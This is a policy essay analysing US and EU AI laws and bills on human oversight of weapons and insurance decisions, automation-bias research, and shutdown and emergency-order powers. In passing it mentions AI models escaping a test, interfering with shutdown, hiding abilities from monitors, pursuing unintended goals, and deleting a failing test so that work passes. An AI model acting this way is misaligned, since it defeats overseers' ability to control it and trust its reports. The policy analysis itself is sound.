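Deterrence is much weaker against someone who wants to kill thousands of people. Making a biological weapon is already a federal crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison, so a new ban on using AI to do it would add very little. Investigators also may not find the culprit quickly. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to prepare charges against a government scientist, who died before prosecutors could file them. A prison sentence would not deter an AI agent acting on its own, so the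 law would have to deter the company that ran it, most likely by making the company liable for the damage.

The last premise is that the law can respond in time. Face-swapped pornographic videos began to spread on Reddit in late 2017, and the federal duty to remove them began eight and a half years later. Thousands of victims went without that remedy, but the law was still useful when it came. A late response can also help victims of fraud, since a court can sometimes return the money, but it can't undo a pandemic. Police can arrest someone for preparing a biological weapon before an attack, but only if they learn of the preparations. With AI agents, the delay may be shorter but still too long. OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice what its own agents were doing.

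Restricting use is therefore a reasonable main policy for fraud, where the harm is limited and the culprit is a person. For biological weapons, use restrictions need to be combined with rules that apply before release. For AI agents acting on their own, they need to be combined with rules on how developers contain and monitor those agents.

Another response is to make society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between expecting superintelligence to remake society and defending the status quo. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They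 also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this would lead to superintelligence.

If AI is adopted slowly, legislators have more time than the list of new models suggests. But harmful uses may spread faster than useful ones, because hospitals and banks have to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before AI changes much of their work, and attackers don't. The person who reportedly used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks, for example, didn't need an institution's approval.

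That strengthens the case for resilience, since resilience doesn't depend on knowing who the attacker is. A bank that calls customers back on a known number before sending a large transfer can stop a fake-voice scam from anywhere. A patched server resists the same attack whether a criminal or an unsupervised agent launches it. Defenses against disease are slower and more expensive. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences now, but nobody can stockpile a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet.

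## Requiring a person to make or approve a decision

When AI helps insurers refuse claims or the military choose targets, the usual proposal is to keep a person involved, since Congress isn't going to ban those activities themselves. A human-oversight mandate may require that person to make the decision, to approve it, or only to watch and be able to step in.

### Three jobs for a person

Suppose an insurer uses AI to review requests for knee surgery. A physician might decide each request after reading the patient's file and the AI's opinion. The AI might instead draft refusals that take effect only when a physician approves them, or send refusals itself while a physician watches and can cancel any that look wrong. Military writers call a person who must approve each action a "human in the loop" and a person who watches a "human on the loop".

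An AI that needs a physician's approval to refuse surgery can't issue refusals while the physician is at lunch, but one that is only supervised can. Supervision suits decisions that can't wait. A ship's crew can't approve every shot at a volley of incoming missiles, so navies let some defensive guns fire automatically while a sailor watches. The difference between deciding and approving is harder to see from outside, because both end with a physician's signature. But a physician who only approves can adopt the AI's opinion instead of forming their own, which deciding requires.

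Bills often don't specify whether a person must approve a decision or only oversee it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), H.R. 9729, would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any decision to use an autonomous or AI-enabled system to kill intentionally. The "or" would let the Pentagon choose among these, and a sailor watching a screen probably counts as oversight. Requiring a person to approve each target would remove that choice. It would also rule out some weapons that have to act faster than a person can approve, though the bill already exempts missile defense.

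### Nuclear launch

In 2023, Senator Ed Markey and three House members introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have banned federal spending on autonomous weapons that launch nuclear weapons, or select targets for them, without "meaningful human control", according to the bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill lapsed. A president who questions advisers for an hour clearly has meaningful control, but an officer with 30 seconds to confirm a machine's plan may not. Even requiring a person to control the choice of target wouldn't settle how much that person has to know about it.

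Congress did enact a milder provision in December 2024, section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2025. Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* quotes its main sentence, which makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One of those safeguards is "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* gives the section's title, which includes "Sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal force.

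Still, "positive human actions" is clearer than "meaningful human control". It requires someone to act, such as by turning a key, so a missile can't launch just because a supervisor failed to object. But this safeguard covers only carrying out the president's decision, not the warning that leads to it. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, notes in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon went further and promised to keep a person in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, ExecutiveGov reports.

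Early warning matters because a president might have only minutes to respond. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. If an AI had sent the warning straight to the leadership, a person would still have made the decision, but no officer would have questioned the evidence first.

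In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a firmer rule in its defense bill for fiscal 2027. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rule would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". It wouldn't stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

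The committee's rule is a usage restriction, because it forbids using AI for a specified purpose. It is also an oversight mandate, because someone has to decide whether to launch, and barring AI from making that decision leaves it to a person. A ban on deepfakes has no such effect, since nobody needs to make a deepfake. But the committee's rule controls only who decides, so a president who accepted an AI's recommendation without reading the reasons would apparently comply.

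### Autonomous weapons

For other weapons, the main text is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon can meet this design requirement even if its operator approves every target without reviewing it.

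Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the revision for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as before. The ambiguity is partly deliberate. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, describes the phrase as central to the American position in UN talks. The United States argued there in 2018 that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea needs less supervision than a drone looking for people in a city. But this flexibility leaves the Pentagon to judge its own compliance, and the Pentagon can rewrite a directive without asking Congress.

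The directive also excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it probably doesn't cover software that recommends a target to a pilot, even if the pilot almost always agrees. A House subcommittee wants controls on AI used for "target development" and "engagement recommendation", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

The Senate committee's bill would put the directive's phrase into law. The Arms Control Association reports that it would require operators to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and take manual control, and would require records of how each system selected its targets. These rules would provide for human supervision but wouldn't require anyone to approve each strike. The bill would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

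The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" by how dangerous a weapon would be if it failed. Level 1 means that failure would pose little or no risk to people, and Level 2 means that it would pose a moderate to high risk. The definition doesn't specify what a person must do at either level. The sponsors could fix this by attaching a duty to each level, such as requiring a person to approve every target at Level 2.

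Some of the committee's wording comes from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The bill's duties to allow supervision and intervention apply only "when appropriate given system design", so the Pentagon could argue that a weapon designed without a way for people to intervene doesn't need one. Congress should leave that phrase out of any final law.

A vote to begin debate on the committee's bill failed in July, with 50 senators in favor and 60 needed (LegiScan, *US SB4784*, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, is a separate text. The committee's AI rules will become law only if the version both chambers pass includes them.

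### Insurance claims and Europe's Article 14

The Protecting Patients From Automated Denials Act (H.R. 9734) would define the person's job more clearly by requiring a physician to review and attest to each AI-based refusal. A Medicare Advantage plan could still approve treatments automatically. Physicians would therefore review the decisions where a mistake could deprive a patient of care, but the requirement wouldn't stop a plan from approving a treatment it shouldn't.

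But a person can sign an attestation after very little review. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had flagged the claims, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna said the system sped up payment for routine tests and didn't stop patients from getting care. Those reviews took place after treatment, but a physician could refuse to authorize care in advance just as quickly unless regulators checked how long each review took.

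Article 14 of the EU's AI Act gives more detail on what the person needs. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's recommendations. A separate article requires organizations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The EU has postponed these duties for most high-risk systems until December 2027.

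Article 14 mostly requires that a person be able to intervene, not that a person approve each decision. But when a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. European or national law can waive this requirement for police and border agencies.

The practical difference between these texts is what happens if the person does nothing.

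| Text | Person's job | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" judgment | Depends on the weapon |
| Section 1638 | Positive action to carry out a nuclear order | No launch |
| Senate committee's bill, conventional weapons | Supervise, with the ability to intervene | The weapon may proceed |
| H.R. 9729 | Oversight or approval | Depends on which the Pentagon chooses |
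| H.R. 9734 | Review and attest | No refusal based on AI |
| EU Article 14, most systems | Oversee, with the ability to intervene | The decision may stand |
| EU Article 14, remote identification | Two people confirm | No action on the match |

### Whether human checks work

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 policies. Some restricted "solely" automated decisions, some stressed that officials could overrule the algorithm, and some required "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from research on human behavior that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because the agency and the vendor can both point to the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

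The word "solely" is especially easy to get around, since adding any person to the decision may be enough. The EU's top court made this harder in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. American courts could read "rely on" in H.R. 9734 similarly.

Later experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Half saw correct advice from a chatbot, and the rest saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. The trial was small. It also had no untrained group, so the training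 may have helped somewhat, but it didn't stop the wrong advice from lowering physicians' scores.

In hiring, a reviewer who sees one reasonable recommendation at a time may not notice a pattern of bias. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose among job candidates with help from a simulated AI. People who had no AI, or an unbiased one, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. People whose AI favored one race favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. This is a problem for bills such as the No Robot Bosses Act, which rely on human oversight to protect workers, because a person with the final say over every hire could still reproduce the software's discrimination.

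Experience helps reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, they gave the correct rating only 20% and 46% of the time, respectively.

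The problem may get worse as AI improves, because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. A reviewer who has approved 200 good recommendations in a row faces a similar task. The final decisions may still improve because a better AI makes fewer mistakes, but the reviewer contributes less to them.

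Involving a person in a decision sometimes makes the result worse. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better. The Coons-Reed bill makes some allowance for this, since it would exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense found it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

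These experiments didn't test soldiers or insurance doctors on the job, where mistakes have real consequences and colleagues may notice them. Reviewers on the job also work under quotas and for much longer than an hour, so it's hard to tell whether the laboratory results understate or overstate how well people oversee AI at work.

### A thousand targets in a day

Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) that Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each, and ten people would have about 14 minutes. To spend an hour on each target, the military would need 42 reviewers on duty at all times, which would take 125 people working eight-hour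 shifts.

These are averages, calculated as if all the reviewing happened that day. Planners had probably studied many of the targets long before, which would have given them more time. But a file that was accurate when it was approved may be wrong by the day of the strike, so reviewers still need time at the end to check what has changed.

One American strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive,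 Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

The public record therefore doesn't establish whether AI selected the school, or whether a reviewer had any sign that it was a school. The statement "A human makes the final decision" also leaves out how long that person had to decide and what they saw. If the main cause was an old file, a careful person who read only that file could have made the same mistake without any AI.

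H.R. 9729 comes closest to addressing this kind of error. For five years after enactment, a commander or operator would have to verify each target with a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". But a ten-year-old map drawn by hand would qualify, and so would a database that had supplied the AI's information in the first place. The sponsors could require the second source to be recent and independent of the AI's data. If each check took half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for about 63 people. The military has enough people to do this, but in a fast-moving war it might object to the delay. The bill would require the Pentagon to report how often its procedures prevented or delayed the use of force.

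### Making the check worth having

Supporters of oversight mandates can accept nearly all of this evidence and reply that the problem is badly designed checks. A law could require enough reviewers for the number of decisions, so that a military or an insurer that wanted to go faster would have to hire more of them. A minimum time per case would be easier to evade, since a physician can leave a file open without reading it.

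Training seems to help most if it keeps people able to do the work without the machine. Kelly's U.S. Senate bill would regularly test operators on identifying targets manually. The order of work also matters. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested, with 199 people, designs that made users think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by giving their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but people liked them less. Thinking first also takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

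The person also needs to be able to refuse without being punished. STAT reported in 2023 that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1% of an algorithm's prediction. The company said the tool was a guide and didn't decide coverage. An employee with that target has very little authority, even if the law formally gives them the decision. Kelly's bill would let operators report doubts about a weapon's reliability without fear of reprisal, but it doesn't expressly protect an operator who declines to approve a strike.

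Even a little extra work can discourage reviewers from refusing an AI's recommendation. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct any error they flagged accepted more of the wrong suggestions. If refusing a recommendation takes a page of explanation and approving it takes one click, reviewers will approve too much, so the form should take equally long to complete for either decision.

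Regulators can also audit how often reviewers overrule the AI. A low rate may mean that the AI is accurate or that the reviewers are inattentive, so the auditor needs an independent check. Suppose an AI drafts 10,000 refusals and physicians correctly overturn 50. A separate panel, which can't see the AI's advice, examines 500 of the remaining refusals and finds that 20, or 4%, are wrong. This suggests that the physicians missed about 400 wrong refusals and caught only one in nine. Airports test screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays they examine, and an insurer could test its reviewers with invented claims. The military should probably use false targets only in exercises, since a reviewer who approved one in a real operation could get someone killed.

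Green would require an agency to produce such evidence and submit it for public review before adopting an algorithm. The defense bills take a partly similar approach. The Coons-Reed bill would require the Pentagon to show, before fielding a weapon, that its interfaces and training let operators exercise judgment. Kelly's bill would have the Pentagon's testing office publish benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. That office may not have enough staff to do this, since the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports.

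Even if the person catches few mistakes, a mandate may be worth having because a named person can explain the decision to an investigator and, if they were reckless, face punishment. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told a reporter that Congress was responding to concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain" (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). H.R. 9729 would require the Pentagon to identify whoever is responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force. Senator Adam Schiff's bill would also require it to designate an accountable commander for each engagement involving these weapons, according to The Debrief.

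The named person may take the blame for a system they couldn't control. Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Blaming an operator who had 86 seconds to approve a strike would be unfair. Congress could reduce the problem by also holding the commander who set that pace responsible, and by requiring a record of how much time and information the operator had.

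## Shutdown requirements and emergency orders

A *shutdown requirement* obliges the developer to keep the technical ability to turn off its model. Turning off the model stops all of its decisions, whereas a physician who rejects an AI's recommendation stops only one. An *emergency order* is a government command to stop or restrict the model, whether or not the developer agrees. A developer that can turn off its model may hesitate to do so because every hour offline costs money, and an order achieves little if the developer has no quick way to obey it.

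The AI Kill Switch Act provides for both shutdown requirements and emergency orders. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act provides for emergency orders but does not require developers to build models they can quickly turn off. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wants the bill to include language on containing models.

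### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said "no law guarantees" that developers can shut down their most powerful models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

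The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have 90 days to write the rules. A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from producing output, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down entirely. CISA would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to an earlier version, but it would not have to adopt any of them.

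A company doesn't violate the act if it corrects a "technical defect" within 30 days of discovering it, which could badly weaken the requirement. This exemption is presumably meant for small faults, but it would apparently also cover a switch that fails in an emergency, as long as the company fixes it within 30 days. It would be safer to require regular drills and allow the 30 days only for faults that a drill reveals.

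The company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. Some incidents involve serious harm, such as unintended conduct by the model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in economic damage. Others count even if they cause no harm, including interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, a model hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring system, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

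That last definition is very broad. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair some software, and the model deletes the test that the software was failing. The model has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and a company with millions of users might see this every day. The company would have to send CISA many trivial reports or decide for itself which incidents Congress meant. The bill lists more serious examples, such as disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting, and limiting the definition to those would help.

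The bill exempts incidents during red-teaming "or other structured testing." Developers need an exemption because they deliberately provoke bad behavior in tests, but Broadband Breakfast points out that the July breach that prompted the bill began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, so a lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the model escaped. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing." Ending the exemption once a model affects anything outside the test would close this gap.

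The Secretary of Homeland Security could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of a covered incident after determining that it had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to notify users where practicable and preserve the model's weights and records so that investigators could study what went wrong. The Secretary couldn't act before an incident occurred, even if a laboratory test showed that a model could help make a nerve agent.

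The order would have no expiry date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company would have 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington. A company that needed 70 days to fix its model would miss both deadlines, and the bill provides no procedure for asking the government to lift the order.

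Ignoring an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. The smallest company the bill covers has $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, or about $1.4 million a day, so the higher penalty would soon ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, could pay the penalty with one-seventh of its revenue, so the bill's provision for asking a court to intervene matters more against a company that size.

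### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill doesn't require an incident first. An order could therefore stop a training run or the internal use of a model that no customer has used. It could apply to any frontier developer, including those too small to be subject to most of the bill's other duties.

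The word "imminent" may add very little to the bill. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Read literally, this covers a model that might well help someone build a weapon in three years, because the risk is present today even if the harm is years away. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan repeats the definition without narrowing it. The sponsors could require harm that is likely to occur before ordinary regulation could prevent it.

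The Secretary could limit an order to particular customers, purposes or ways of accessing the model, or make it depend on whether the developer has a certain safeguard. For example, an order might block virology questions from anonymous accounts until the developer installed a better filter. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so the developer couldn't avoid it by renaming the model or distilling it into a smaller one.

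Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, half the maximum in Lieu's bill, but a person who willfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to 10 years.

Section 8 would also be the only way the federal government, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any restriction imposed another way. The provision responds to June's export controls on Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department imposed them after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards, and lifted them later that month, Roll Call reports. LawAI, a legal research group, objected that the government had relied on improvised powers "not designed with anything like frontier AI systems in mind" and had not given the affected company due process.

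The clause might not have stopped the June order, because the government could have said it was worried about foreign access, or about hacking that would do less than $1 billion in damage. An official who claimed a smaller danger would therefore have more legal tools than one who claimed a catastrophe. Extending the clause to any restriction on safety grounds would prevent this, but it would also limit powers unrelated to AI.

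The two bills also conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, no other law could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly referred to section 8, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both, a company could challenge a Homeland Security order as unauthorized, and the government would have to argue that the order was based on a past incident rather than an imminent risk. A sentence in either bill could settle which agency acts first. More overlap is possible, since three House members released an outline for another bipartisan safety bill in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)).

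### From first notice to expiry

The table gives a timeline for a case in which a very large developer's outside auditor finds a danger and refers it to Commerce. Days run from when the Secretary serves the order. The timeline is based on the Secretary giving three days' notice and everyone else using nearly all the time the bill allows.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −6 | The auditor concludes that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
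| −3 | The auditor tells the Secretary, at the 72-hour limit; the Secretary notifies the developer and offers it a chance to fix the problem |
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | The developer asks for a hearing, on the last day allowed |
| 40 | Deadline for the hearing and the Secretary's decision |
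| 44 | The Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order; the developer sues |
| 54 | Deadline for the court to set a schedule |
| 134 | The final order expires unless the Secretary renews it |

The process would take 137 days from first notice to expiry. The Secretary could skip the notice if the danger was too imminent to wait, but would have to explain why in writing.

A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force. If the developer asks for a hearing and the Secretary never decides, the order lapses. Delay therefore hurts the government, rather than the company as it does under the AI Kill Switch Act. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but can renew a final order for 90 days at a time, without limit, by making a new finding each time.

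The developer can also ask the Secretary to lift the order early, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must lift the order if the developer meets the order's conditions or the danger has passed.

### Hearings after the fact

The Fifth Amendment usually entitles a company to a hearing before the government shuts down its business, but courts allow exceptions in emergencies. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize and destroy spoiled food without a hearing because the owner could sue afterward. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it upheld a law that let inspectors close dangerous mines immediately. The law required the government to answer a mine operator's request for temporary relief within five days, and the operator could then go to court.

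Both AI bills probably satisfy the basic rule, but section 8 makes a developer wait much longer than the mining law did. The Secretary has 30 days to decide after a hearing request, and no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one. If the provisional order lapses first, a court may never review it. Forty-five days is a long time in an industry where a developer's lead may last only a few months.

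Food recalls are another comparison. Since 2011, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to order a company to recall food after giving it a chance to do so voluntarily.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | FDA food recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | A covered incident has occurred | Present or impending catastrophic risk | Reasonable probability of contaminated or mislabeled food causing serious harm |
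| Company's first chance to object | Petition within 48 hours; answer due in five days | Before the order if time allows; otherwise a decision within 30 days of its request | Hearing within two days of an order to stop distribution |
| Court review | Available at once | Only after a final order, except for some constitutional claims | Under general administrative law |
| Expiry | None | 45 days, then 90, renewable | None, but the FDA must withdraw an order without adequate grounds |

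Combining the early access to court in Lieu's bill with the expiry dates in section 8 would protect developers better than either does alone. The two-day hearing for food companies would be hard to copy, because no test for catastrophic risk is comparable to a laboratory test for salmonella. A food recall also usually covers one product or batch, while shutting down a single AI model could affect thousands of businesses that have built products on it.

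At a section 8 hearing, the Secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and prove that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but in federal contracting rules it means enough information for a reasonable belief, which is well short of showing that something is more likely than not. That standard is sensible for the first few days of an emergency but weak for keeping a product off the market for months. The Secretary also chooses the hearing officer, so a developer may not get an independent decision-maker until the case reaches court. The court can overturn a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but it wouldn't decide the scientific questions from scratch.

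### Finding out in time

Officials can use an emergency power only if they know about the emergency. If a developer took 14 days to notice a covered incident, about as long as OpenAI took in July, and then used its full 15 days to report it, Homeland Security would learn of it after 29 days. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would cut the total to 17 days, 14 of which would pass before the developer noticed the incident.

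The FRONTIER Act gives officials other sources of information. Large developers must regularly send Commerce a summary of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, and very large ones must have an outside auditor. Members of the public, presumably including employees, can also report incidents confidentially. The Under Secretary for AI Security must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an engineer's warning could go unread even though the company's own report was reviewed.

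The FRONTIER Act also has a mistake in how it routes its most urgent warnings. A developer has 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but the report goes to a law enforcement agency, which may be a local police department. Commerce, which can issue the emergency order, may not hear about the incident for another two days. Requiring the developer to tell both within 24 hours would add almost no burden.

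Short deadlines produce poor reports because a developer may not understand an incident on the first day. The FRONTIER Act handles this fairly well by letting developers amend their reports. Homeland Security could accept a two-line warning within 24 hours and a full account by the 15th day.

### Copies on other companies' computers

A developer may sell one model through several cloud companies, each running copies in its own data centers, so turning off the developer's servers would leave those copies running. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a cloud company only if that company itself meets the revenue test, so a smaller host would not have to keep a switch. Developers could solve most of this problem with contracts that require hosts to stop running the model on request, and CISA could require developers to include that term.

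Section 8 binds anyone who knows about an order and acts "in concert or participation" with the developer. That should include a cloud company selling the model on the developer's behalf. It probably wouldn't include a stranger who downloaded published weights a year earlier, and the section wouldn't help against a copy that nobody could find.

Published weights create a worse problem for Lieu's bill, since a company can't maintain the ability to stop a model running on other people's machines. Taken literally, the requirement could prevent covered companies from publishing the weights of their strongest models. Lieu may not intend this, since in August he stressed the danger from "advanced closed-weight models" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). When updating the bill's definitions, the Secretary could limit the duty to copies that a company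 or its contractors control.

The military might also object that a supplier could use a shutdown switch during an operation. Judge Lin found that Anthropic couldn't shut down Claude once the Pentagon had it, and the AI Kill Switch Act has no exception for military networks, so Anthropic might have had to build such a switch. Letting the Pentagon control the switch for its own copies would be a reasonable compromise, provided that somebody outside the unit using the model could order the shutdown.

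### Hospitals and other customers

Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarize patients' records and check prescriptions. If a shutdown order stops the model at noon, doctors have to do that work themselves, probably with too few people on duty. A sudden software failure affects a hospital in much the same way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals around the world postponed procedures.

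Shutting down a dangerous model can do more harm than leaving it on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a full shutdown would cost customers $50 million a day and that the model has a 1% chance each day of causing a $1 billion attack. The expected damage is $10 million a day, so a full shutdown would cost five times what it saves. If disabling the model's hacking abilities cost $3 million a day and removed 80% of the risk, it would prevent $8 million a day in expected damage. If the attack would cost $10 billion, a full shutdown would be worthwhile too, though disabling the hacking abilities would still cost far less.

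Both bills permit partial measures, but neither requires the official issuing an order to weigh the harm to customers. CISA must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its general rules, but an individual order only has to be proportionate to the incident. A grave incident could therefore justify a shutdown that closed half the country's emergency rooms. Section 8 requires an order to include a timeline for compliance, which could give hospitals a week while cutting off new accounts immediately. Congress could require the official to state in writing how a shutdown would affect essential services and why a narrower order wouldn't work.

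Customers would also need to know that an order was coming. Lieu's bill requires the developer to notify them as soon as practicable. Section 8 doesn't, and it requires the Secretary to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so a hospital might not learn of a provisional order until the AI system stops working.

Advance notice won't help a hospital that has no alternative to the model. Someone has to require hospitals and power companies to keep a fallback, such as a second supplier or staff who can still do the work by hand. Their existing regulators could do that without waiting for an AI law. Fallbacks would also make a shutdown order more credible, because officials will be reluctant to turn off a model if they expect patients to die as a result.

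### Orders for political ends

Critics fear that officials would use a shutdown power against companies they dislike. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab*, warned that Lieu's bill would let the government shut down AI "on a whim". This overstates the power, since the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred and choose a proportionate response. But almost any unintended behavior might count as an incident, so an official looking for an excuse could probably find one. An order could also target a single user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or even the company's terms of service.

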